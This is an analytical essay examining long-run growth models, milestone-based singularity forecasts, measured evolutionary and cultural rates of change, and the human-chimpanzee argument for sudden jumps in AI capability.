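Moravec compared the growth of animal brains directly with the growth of computers. Robin Hanson treats brain growth as the first of a few long periods in the history of life and the economy, which he calls growth modes. Within each mode, some quantity doubles at a roughly constant interval, and each mode is far faster than the one before. He extrapolated the series to estimate how fast the world economy will grow next.

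### Hanson's four modes

The simplest version is Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list. It starts half a billion years ago, when animals began getting larger and smarter. The mass of the largest brain has since doubled about three times every hundred million years. The population of our human-like ancestors grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about four million when farming began, some ten thousand years ago. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so each took roughly 225,000 years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, but he thought the change from farming to industry was still under way and that the doubling time would fall to about six years.

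| Mode | What doubles | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Mass of the largest brain | 33 million years | |
| Hunting | Human population | 225,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | Human population | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | World output | about 6 years (expected) | 150 times |

Hanson found these speed-ups remarkably consistent and assumed that the next one would be similar. Speeding up growth by a factor of 150 to 250 would shorten a six-year doubling time to between 9 and 15 days. Hanson's own range is 7 to 16 days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year.

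The 7 days at the bottom of his range correspond to a speed-up of about 300. The only ratio that large in the essay is between the growth of brains and the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years. That expansion has no obvious connection to the economy.

Hanson estimated when the next mode would start by counting the doublings in earlier ones. Hunting went through about nine doublings and farming through seven and a half. Industry had gone through slightly more than nine by 2004, so the next mode was due if industry followed those two precedents. But the largest brains had gone through 16 doublings, and matching that would leave industry about seven more. Hanson allowed 70 years for these, so the next mode would start by about 2074 at the latest.

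He also suggested that each mode may have to wait until the previous one reaches a certain scale, since culture needs large brains, farming needs enough hunters and industry needs enough farmers. For the next mode, he looked for something that could greatly reduce the economy's largest cost. Labour receives about 70% of world income, and land and energy receive little, so he chose machines that can do almost everything people do. Factories can make these machines as fast as the economy needs them, whereas the number of workers grows only as fast as the population. In his illustration, world economic growth is 6% in 2040, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

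Finney wondered how this fitted with Hanson's earlier paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth, because the world takes so long to absorb even something as useful as the computer. The essay partly answers this by explaining that ordinary computers mostly make workers more productive, so growth still depends on the number of workers. It would no longer do so if machines could replace them.

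### Two doubling times for brains

Hanson's doubling time for brains is more than twice Moravec's 15 million years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, derived it from a 1983 paper by Dale Russell. The mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years, and relative brain size had doubled about every 50 million. Relative brain size here means brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, so the two rates combine as

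1/50 + (2/3 × 1/70) ≈ 0.0295 doublings per million years,

or one doubling every 34 million years.

Moravec used the mass of the largest nervous system directly, and his 33 doublings take it from half a microgram to five kilograms. Hanson's 16 doublings multiply it by only about 65,000, so if they end at the same size, the largest brain at the start of the Cambrian weighed about 0.08 grams. Half a microgram looks far too small, because some Cambrian predators grew to tens of centimetres. Hanson's method has a different weakness, which is that it combines two of Russell's rates. If one rate describes the heaviest animals and the other describes those with the largest brains for their size, the combined figure doesn't match any real animal, because the heaviest animals don't have the largest brains for their size.

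With Moravec's figure, the speed-up from brains to hunting falls from 150 to 67, and the longest forecast doubling time rises from 16 days to 33. The effect on timing is much larger. If the brain mode lasted for 33 doublings, industry would have had 24 doublings left in 2004 instead of seven. At ten years per doubling, the latest date for the next mode moves from about 2074 to about 2244.

### Testing the model

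Hanson fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Only two of them date from before 10,000 BC, and they are based on populations of 10,000 at the start and half a million around 750,000 BC. His doubling time for the hunting economy therefore depends on a line through about three points. The genetic study that supplied the first estimate concluded only that researchers "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, which does not establish that growth was exponential.

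He tried two ways of joining the modes. One simply adds four exponential curves. The other joins three with the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs of an older and a newer mode. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and if a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The average errors are almost the same, 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the formula, but the forecasts are not. The formula gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the sum gives anything from 18 days to four years. Hanson preferred the formula, partly because the sum needed an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that was hard to interpret. His first announcement of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), had given a range of one month to four years.

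Hanson then checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, while the sum predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. With the data up to 1900, the preferred formula gave a final doubling time for industry of 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years it gave with the full data, but it dated the changeover to 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

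Growth since then has been slower than Hanson projected. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of 19 years. Hanson's projection had the doubling time falling from 15 years towards six. The six-year figure comes from fitting a curve, and the world economy has never grown that fast. If the industrial economy's real doubling time is 19 years, it grows only 47 times as fast as the farming economy did, and the economy in the next growth mode would double every one to five months. In a 2016 interview published by Fox Business, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, Hanson described the transitions more loosely as "50 or more times faster".

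Archaeology offers a separate test. According to Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, if hunting was a single mode, growth should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists once believed in a sudden burst of creativity in Europe about 50,000 years ago, which would contradict that prediction. Hanson quotes a report that the evidence had turned against such a burst. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that the roots of modern behaviour go back some 300,000 years in Africa. Later work found that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan was full of artefacts typical of much later sites.

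This evidence somewhat supports Hanson, since it could have contradicted him. But none of these finds gives a doubling time, and the absence of a sudden burst is consistent with almost any theory of gradual change. The settlement in Jordan is also in slight tension with his model, in which farming replaced hunting much more abruptly than industry replaced farming. Hanson admits the data on the animal, hunting and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

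Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is more critical of such data, finding most estimates of growth before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the economist Michael Kremer's widely used figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Hanson's output series relies on the same population estimates, so his 900-year doubling time for farming has the same problem.

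Small errors in population estimates can greatly change the growth rates calculated from them. If the world had 200 million people in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,300 years. If it had 300 million in AD 1 instead, the doubling time was about 2,600 years. A commenter on Garfinkel's post thought that real errors could easily be much larger than this factor of 1.5.

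Garfinkel mainly criticized the theory that growth has accelerated continuously as the economy has grown, which is a rival to Hanson's model. Roodman developed a version of this theory in which, leaving aside random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. If this continued, output would become infinite, at a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but he suggests that the economy may be less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that it could grow enormously or collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

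Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does. This is closer to Hanson's picture, though Hanson describes a series of jumps. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with three exponentials has many more adjustable numbers and so should fit better even if it is wrong. That makes it hard to know what to conclude from Hanson's finding that his own models had an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola.

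### What three speed-ups can support

Even if all of Hanson's figures are right, he has only three speed-ups, which his preferred fit puts at factors of about 158, 239 and 147. If they are independent draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95% prediction interval for the fourth runs from about 48 to 650, which means a doubling time of between 3.5 and 48 days. Using Moravec's figure for brains widens the range of doubling times to between 17 hours and 14 months.

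The assumption of a single distribution is doubtful. Brain mass, population and economic output are different quantities, and Hanson concedes that the growth of brains isn't obviously growth in output. His explanation for the transitions also doesn't imply any particular speed-up. A minimum scale might explain why farming had to wait for enough hunters, but not why farming populations should grow 250 times faster than hunting ones.

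Hanson's confidence has varied. In the May 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that anyone who took the model seriously would find it hard to avoid expecting a dramatic change within a century. By December, Hanson (2000) had softened this to say that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear in that time, which is about the right level of confidence. In the 2004 essay, he was more confident again, promising a "remarkably precise prediction".

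The history still gives some reason to take much faster growth seriously. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes an "ignorance perspective". On this view, even someone who distrusts every detailed model of long-run growth should assign some probability to another large acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly in the past. The argument doesn't depend on a doubling time for Cambrian brains, but it can't be used to forecast how fast the next growth mode would be.

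### Lists of accelerating milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument from events instead of measured quantities. His "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that technological change is exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how the idea began with computer hardware and grew into a claim about the purpose of the universe. To support the law, Kurzweil used a series of major events that begins with the formation of our galaxy and ends with the decoding of DNA, according to Korotayev in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events get shorter towards the present. Kurzweil expects a "singularity" in 2045, when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

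A chosen list of events tends to produce such a line whether or not change is accelerating. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point would lie far below the diagonal only if the next event on the list came soon afterwards, and few people would pick two milestones from the same thousand years of the Stone Age.

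Suppose a historian picks three events from every tenfold span of time, at 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago, and so on towards the present. The gap after each event is 54% of that event's age, so plotting the gaps against the ages gives a straight line. A historian who followed the same rule in 1500 would have drawn the same line, and history would have seemed to be converging on 1500.

Logarithmic axes also hide errors. On an axis that spans ten orders of magnitude, a twofold error in a date moves the point by only 3% of the axis. Some of the dates are badly wrong. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) gives a widely used list of 28 milestones, each dated by averaging a cluster of events. It puts the Cambrian explosion 430 million years ago, over 100 million years too late, because the same milestone includes the first trees and reptiles.

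The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made such a list in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), with each interval half as long as the one before. Modern humans start to spread from Africa about 41,000 years before an end point around 2040, the bow and arrow arrives about 20,000 years before it, farming about 10,000 and writing about 5,000. He warns readers that he has a personal interest in the date, since he would be 77 in 2040 and would very much like to see it. He adds that people and history books may devote equal amounts of memory to longer and longer intervals as they go further into the past, which would make recent events seem to crowd together at any time in history.

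The end point also depends on who makes the list. Roodman describes an early list by François Meyer, who in 1947 dated four upswings in human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each interval is about 40% as long as the one before. If the intervals kept shrinking at that rate, they would reach zero shortly before 2200, about 150 years later than Kurzweil's date.

In *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, Peter Turney (1999) believes that evolution is accelerating but doubts that counting innovations can show it. He points out that records of the recent past are better than those of the distant past, and that there are more innovators because the human population has grown. Somebody also has to decide how important an innovation must be before it counts.

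Turney used a computer simulation to suggest that evolution could accelerate. Each simulated organism had 50 traits and 50 genetic switches that determined whether each trait could mutate. The ideal set of traits changed at regular intervals. The switches did not affect an organism's own fitness, but the share that allowed mutation rose from about 50% to 95%, where it levelled off, and the population improved more in each interval. The effect depended on how often the ideal traits changed.

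For real evolution, he proposed three tests that don't require counting innovations. If evolution is accelerating, life should spread into barren territory and recover from mass extinctions increasingly quickly, and newer species should displace older ones sooner. The last test is particularly useful because several other proposed evolutionary trends imply that species should last longer.

The physicist Theodore Modis also compiled milestones, but he rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He thinks they follow an S-shaped curve, with change fastest around now and slower afterwards. He says in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. This is a fair test of the exponential forecast, but it depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone, and someone else might have included the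 smartphone or AlexNet.

Modis had forecast the next milestone for about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. He calls this a forecast of "complexity", which he calculates from the dates of milestones instead of measuring. He assumes that all major milestones are equally important and defines the complexity each adds as its importance divided by the time until the next. The figure for AI, 0.035, is therefore roughly one divided by the 29 years from 2023 to 2052. Under this formula, moving the arrival of AI from 2033 to 2023 also raises the complexity added by the internet, which he dates to about 1995, by more than a third.

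Modis acknowledges that people forget older events and that "this by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He replies that the very greatest events should still be remembered after 700,000 years, and that his curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten. His replies address important events missing from the list, but not minor recent ones that are included only because people haven't had time to forget them. His new data also include 25 milestones suggested by ChatGPT, which was trained on writing by people with the same bias.

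Other researchers still use the method. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) fits a hyperbola to two lists of milestones, and the results differ slightly because the lists contain different events. Researchers have now used very similar sets of events as evidence for an exponential, for a hyperbola that reaches infinity and for an S-curve that is about to slow down.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, use a geological scheme to divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras. They split the latest era, which began in 2017, into four epochs. The period from 1956 to 1986 is a single era, while events such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022 start new epochs. A historian writing in 2060 would probably not divide the years around 2020 so finely.

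Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, count AI systems instead of choosing a few great events. They fit a series of S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known systems since 1950 and find that the current wave grows fastest around 2024. Without a fundamental breakthrough, they expect it to decline around 2035 to 2040. All of Turney's objections apply, since AI now has far more researchers and better records, and someone had to decide which systems were well known. The data stop in 2023, before the supposed turning point, and S-curves with very different ceilings look much the same until growth has clearly slowed. The count also doesn't measure ability. A 1960s chess program and a 2023 language model each add one to the total, so the count could level off even if each new system were far more capable than the last.

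## Measured rates of change in animals and in artefacts

Biologists and archaeologists can measure ordinary things, such as the depth of a beak or the thickness of a pot, and calculate how fast the measurements change. Counting milestones requires deciding which events matter, and this method avoids much of that problem. Both rates can be expressed in the same unit, so researchers can check whether human technology changes faster than animals do, and by how much.

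### Darwins and haldanes

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested the unit in 1949 and named it after Darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. If a trait measures x₁ at the start and x₂ at the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years, then

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ Δt.

Because of the logarithms, the rate measures only proportional change. If a flea's leg and an elephant's leg both grow by 1% in the same time, their rates of change are the same.

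Human height makes a simple example. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, compares his own generation, with an average height of about 170.7 cm, with his students, who average about 171.6 cm. The difference between the natural logarithms is 0.005. If the two generations are 25 years apart, which is 0.000025 million years, the rate is

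0.005 ÷ 0.000025 = 200 darwins.

The haldane is an alternative unit that uses generations instead of years. It also replaces proportional change with change relative to the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Gingerich takes the standard deviation of height to be 0.05 on the same logarithmic scale, so the change over one generation is

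0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1 haldanes.

He argues only that evolution could have made people taller that quickly, not that it did, since better food could explain the whole difference. Some wild birds are changing at a similar speed. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* reports that in 25 bird populations, events such as egg-laying have shifted earlier in the year as the climate warms, at a median rate of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations per generation.

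Gingerich prefers haldanes because selection works on the differences between individuals and takes effect from one generation to the next. Haldanes also come out the same whether a biologist measures length or volume. In darwins, a growing cube's volume changes three times as fast as its sides, so Frozen Evolution, an online textbook, warns against comparing a change in length with a change in volume. Archaeologists mostly have to use darwins anyway, because they often don't publish standard deviations and nobody knows how long a generation of pots lasts.

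### Why short intervals give high rates

Haldane found that fossil horses had changed at about 0.04 darwins over intervals of 5 to 14 million years. Human height changed at 200 darwins, which is 5,000 times as fast. Much of that difference comes from the length of the intervals, because measured rates of evolution fall as the interval gets longer. Gingerich showed this in 1983, and biologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every kind of evolutionary rate, including rates of change in DNA.

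Reversals are part of the reason. Suppose the beaks in a population of finches become 5% deeper in one year and shrink back the next. The rate is about 49,000 darwins over the first year, but zero over both years. Traits also stop changing. If the beaks become 5% deeper and then stay the same because any other depth would be worse, the rate over 10,000 years is only about 5 darwins. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of how selection varies over time, reports that the net change in a trait hardly depends on the interval, even up to ten million generations. It attributes this to stabilising selection, which keeps a trait close to a best value that itself moves very slowly.

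The growth of the human brain is one of the best-known trends in evolution. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined measurements of 233 fossil skulls from the last 3.2 million years. Brain volume grew at 0.416 darwins, doubling about every 1.7 million years. That is only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. By comparing skulls separated by shorter and longer intervals, Gingerich estimated that the typical change over a single generation was 0.15 standard deviations. If every generation had added that much, brains would have grown by about 19,000 standard deviations instead of 13. Most of the growth happened from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago, with little change in between.

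A steady trend gives the same rate over any interval. The geneticist D. S. Falconer bred mice for large size for 23 generations, and Gingerich found an average rate of about 0.11 haldanes whether he measured it over one generation or three. On logarithmic axes, a plot of rate against interval has a slope of 0 for a steady trend, −0.5 for a random walk, and −1 for a trait that fluctuates around a fixed value. For mice that Falconer left unselected, the slope was −0.84.

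Some biologists think the interval effect is mostly arithmetic. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so plotting it against time means plotting a fraction against its own denominator. De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six well-known datasets in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (2025) and found that differences in the time interval alone accounted for over 99% of the variation in the relationship between rate and time. They recommend studying how much change accumulates instead.

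Measurement error makes the problem worse. A 1% error in an animal's average size adds about 10,000 darwins to a rate measured over one year, but only 0.01 darwins over a million years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested this with 5,886 measurements of change in body size. They paired each amount of change with a random interval, which should destroy any real pattern. A curve fitted to the shuffled data still explained 85.6% of the variation, compared with 86.9% for the real data. They also point out that biologists who study short periods tend to pick cases where they expect change.

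A rate in darwins means little without the interval over which it was measured. A fair comparison between animals and technology has to use the same interval for both.

### Arrowheads, pots and pipe stems

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares how fast artefacts and animals change. Charles Perreault, an anthropologist, collected 573 rates from the archaeological literature, mostly for objects from North America. They cover changes in the length of arrowheads and longhouses, the thickness of cooking pots and window glass, and the diameter of clay pipe stems. For animals, he used 503 rates from existing datasets on living and fossil populations, leaving out laboratory animals and populations that humans had disturbed.

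It wasn't obvious in advance whether animals or artefacts would change faster. Craftsmen can improve a design on purpose and copy ideas from anyone, which should make artefacts change faster. But people also punish those who break with custom, and Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Darwin's finches, meanwhile, change measurably from one year to the next.

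The simple averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. The fastest artefacts, iron and steel points from Saskatchewan, changed at 614,969 darwins, about twice the highest rate for any animal. These figures mix long and short intervals, so Perreault used a form of regression called a mixed model to estimate how the rate depends on the interval, separately for each group. The model also allowed for some studies supplying dozens of rates and others only one. He could then estimate a typical rate for each group at any interval.

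| | Artefacts | Animals | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate over 1 year | 21,989 darwins | 14,707 darwins | 1.5 |
| Rate over 1,000 years | 348.5 darwins | 60.85 darwins | 5.7 |
| Change in size after 1 year | about 2% | about 1.5% | |
| Change in size after 1,000 years | about 42% | about 6% | |

Perreault found no difference between the rates at which the typical artefact and the typical animal change over a month or so. Over one year, the artefact changes about one and a half times as fast, and over a thousand years nearly six times as fast. Both rates fall as the interval grows, but from one year to a thousand the animal rate falls about 240-fold and the artefact rate only 63-fold. So culture's advantage lies more in keeping changes than in making them quickly. An animal population that changes this year will probably change back, while a potter's innovation is more likely to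 survive and be built on.

Even change in artefacts doesn't look much like a steady trend, though. The slope of rate against interval is −0.60 for artefacts and −0.79 for animals, which puts artefacts fairly close to a random walk and animals somewhere between a random walk and no net change. These slopes pool many traits, so some individual artefacts may well have followed a steady trend.

This comparison largely avoids the criticism that the interval effect is just arithmetic, because two rates over the same interval have the same denominator. Measurement error is a bigger problem, because the typical change over one year is only 1.5% or 2%, and an archaeologist with a small sample of pots could easily be wrong by that much. The ratio of 5.7 is more trustworthy than the ratio of 1.5, since an error of 2% makes little difference to a change of 42%.

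Perreault identifies two further problems that may make culture's lead over short intervals look too small. Animals can change shape in direct response to food or climate, without any genetic change. This may inflate their rates over short intervals and so exaggerate how steeply those rates fall as the interval lengthens. Archaeologists also often can't tell whether a community changed its tools quickly or other people moved in with different ones. Perreault used only series in which the same population seemed to have stayed in one place, so he probably missed some of the fastest cultural changes.

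His main result held in two checks. When he removed the fossils, leaving 283 animal rates, the gap between artefacts and animals widened. When he calculated change per generation instead of per year, counting 20 years as a human generation, artefacts still changed faster at every interval. Someone could now repeat the work with far more data on living species. *PROCEED v6.1* (Gorné, Hendry and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 9,263 records from 428 species of animals and plants. But no record covers more than 500 years, so the database can't improve the thousand-year figure.

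Perreault's work also affects the arguments about growth and acceleration in the earlier sections. Archaeologists usually have to measure change in older artefacts over longer intervals, because less has survived, and measured rates are lower over longer intervals. Technological change will therefore seem to speed up towards the present even if it doesn't. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the acceleration that archaeologists see.

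Moravec's factor of ten million has a similar weakness, because it compares an average rate over half a billion years with a rate over a few decades. A brain mass that doubles every 15 million years grows at 0.046 darwins, and a computer capacity that doubles every 18 months grows at about 462,000 darwins. Over 50 years, Perreault's model gives a typical animal trait a rate of about 660 darwins, which makes computers only 700 times as fast. This smaller ratio is no better for forecasting, since it isn't specific to brains and changes over 50 years often reverse. But a ratio that depends so heavily on the chosen interval is a poor basis for predicting when machines will match humans.

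### Songs, novels and cars

In 2020 Ben Lambert, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and their colleagues reported the apparently opposite result, that culture and animals changed at roughly the same rates. They tracked scores of traits in 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles published in the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the traits included loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the attention novelists gave to the English aristocracy. The team compared the changes with long-term studies of Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail.

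Leroi explains that "the songs change, but the music kind of stays the same". Guitar rock goes out of fashion, then sounds fresh again some years later and returns to the charts until listeners tire of it. Over 50 years these swings mostly cancel out, much as they do in finches. In Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*, the team concludes that culture shows little long-term change because of "some constraining force". They suspect this force is taste, because people like things that are slightly new but still familiar.

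In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals in the comparison have a generation time of only about a year. He thought the team should have asked how fast a species with human generation times would evolve. About 20 moth generations fit into one human generation, so if pop songs change as fast as moths, they change far faster than human bodies could. On this reading, the new result supports Perreault's own.

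Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural objects he studied changed faster than human biology. He defended the comparison with moths by arguing that songs also have short generations. A song's offspring are the songs that imitate it, and musicians need about a year to write, record and release one.

Both results can hold because they address different questions. Perreault asked whether culture lets a long-lived species adapt faster than its genes would. Humans are the right comparison for that question, and culture is easily faster. Lambert and colleagues asked whether culture is fast by the standards of living things in general, for which fast-breeding animals are a reasonable comparison.

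The choice of animals also affects the comparison. Biologists had studied these finches, moths and snails for decades because they hoped to watch evolution happen, and according to Scientific American, Lambert and colleagues treated them as close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault's sample was much broader. The cultural data in Lambert's study also cover only about 50 years. In Perreault's model, artefacts change only about three times as fast as animals over that interval. Individual rates commonly differ from his typical values by a factor of four in either direction, so a few unusually fast-evolving animals could easily match the artefacts.

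Neither comparison included the technology that AI forecasters care about. Inside Science reports that Leroi's team couldn't get suitable data on computers or mobile phones, and that Leroi expected computers to be "evolving very fast compared with organic traits". Perreault wrote that it was unclear whether his findings applied to the performance of modern information technology.

### An AI trend in darwins

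It is easy to fill this gap with a misleading number. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the length of task that AI models can complete. It doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold, and the rate is

ln 8 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 2.1 million darwins.

That is about 95 times Perreault's typical rate for artefacts over one year and about 140 times his rate for animals. It doesn't follow that AI is evolving 95 times as fast as earlier technology.

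The most serious problem is that a change in length doesn't measure a change in performance. Potters needed walls thick enough not to break and thin enough to heat quickly, so once they had a good thickness they had little reason to change it, whereas AI developers always want more performance. An archaeologist who studied a data centre in the same way might measure the width of the standard server rack, which has been 19 inches for decades, and calculate a rate of zero darwins. Similarly, if potters had found a much better clay but kept their pots the same thickness, Perreault's data would have shown no improvement.

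Even for performance, the measured rate of change depends on how performance is expressed. Suppose AI models answer 50% of the questions on a test correctly one year and 80% the next. The success rate has risen by a factor of 1.6, or 470,000 darwins. The error rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, or about 916,000 darwins. The second rate is nearly twice the first, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Rates for length and volume differ by a known factor of three, but no fixed factor relates rates for success and error.

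The AI measure is also a hand-picked case. People talk about the length of tasks AI can complete because it has been growing so quickly, whereas Perreault tried to assemble an unbiased sample, which includes many objects that barely changed. The AI measure is only 3.4 times as fast as the fastest-changing of his artefacts, the iron and steel points, at 614,969 darwins. That comparison isn't fair either, because it sets the most extreme of 573 rates against a single AI trend, and the two may be measured over different intervals. But it gives some idea of how much the choice of case can matter.

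Finally, one year is a very short interval. In Perreault's model, artefacts typically change at about 5,500 darwins over ten years, a quarter of the rate over one year. If the AI measure kept doubling every four months for ten years, its rate would stay at 2.1 million darwins, as in any steady trend, and the ratio would rise from 95 to about 375. If it stopped growing after the first year, its rate over the ten years would be 208,000 darwins, and the ratio would fall to about 38. A forecaster would have to know how long the trend will last to choose between these ratios.

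## The gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence for sudden jumps

In the skulls that Gingerich analysed, human brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years, which is slow by everyday standards. Human abilities changed far more. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted some six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees fish for termites with stripped twigs, while humans have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon. The human-chimpanzee argument is that because this gap opened quickly by evolutionary standards, AI too could go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, this is the evidence people usually give for discontinuous progress.

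### A small change with a large effect

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2008 in *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never come across intelligence. The Believer expects early humans, now that they have language, to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic points out that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer answers that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity". He admits that he doesn't know why, but guesses that learning may compound during childhood, like interest, that slightly better abstraction may make the search for ideas much faster, or that one missing part may make the difference between walking and flying.

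In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have the same main parts.
2. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, and relatively few genetic changes lie between them.
3. Humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world.
4. So somewhere between ape and human, a small improvement in brains produced a very large gain in ability.
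5. AI developers may reach a similar point, where a modest improvement produces a very large gain.

Few people dispute the observations about brains, genes and effects, although calling the genetic changes "relatively few" is imprecise. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and some stretches of DNA appear in only one of them. Most of these differences probably do nothing. People disagree about whether better individual brains caused the gain, and whether AI developers could encounter a similar one.

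Yudkowsky wanted the dialogue to show how absurd a correct forecast would have sounded in advance. When a reader asked how it differed from a surface analogy, he replied that it was one, and that if it proved anything the debate would have ended. In 2025 he and Nate Soares repeated the comparison in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and added that nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for AI.

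*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates how a tiny change can have a huge effect with the example of the first nuclear reactor. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new neutrons. Output then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. If the average had been below one, even at 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. An AI system that improves its own design could behave similarly if each improvement makes possible slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

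### What growing brains imply

As Yudkowsky says, the size of the human brain is weaker evidence than it looks. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. He reasons that if quadrupling the size of an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, it would have happened sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly.

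His more careful argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought no further benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain to free energy for other uses. On his account, hominid brains grew even as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have kept bringing enough reproductive benefit to justify the energy it used. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

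Yudkowsky also looks at how long each stage took. Roughly 3.2 million years separate the start of the hominid record he uses from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If every improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. He sees two problems with this argument. The stages depend on which species someone chose as markers, and selection on brains probably became stronger as hominids increasingly competed by being clever, which could hide any increase in difficulty.

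He replies to the second problem with two results from population genetics. If a mutation raises reproduction by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N it takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to do so. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that is

2 × ln(500,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, with a 6% chance of success. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, it would take more than two million years and succeed 0.06% of the time. Brains could hardly have improved at all if each step had brought so little.

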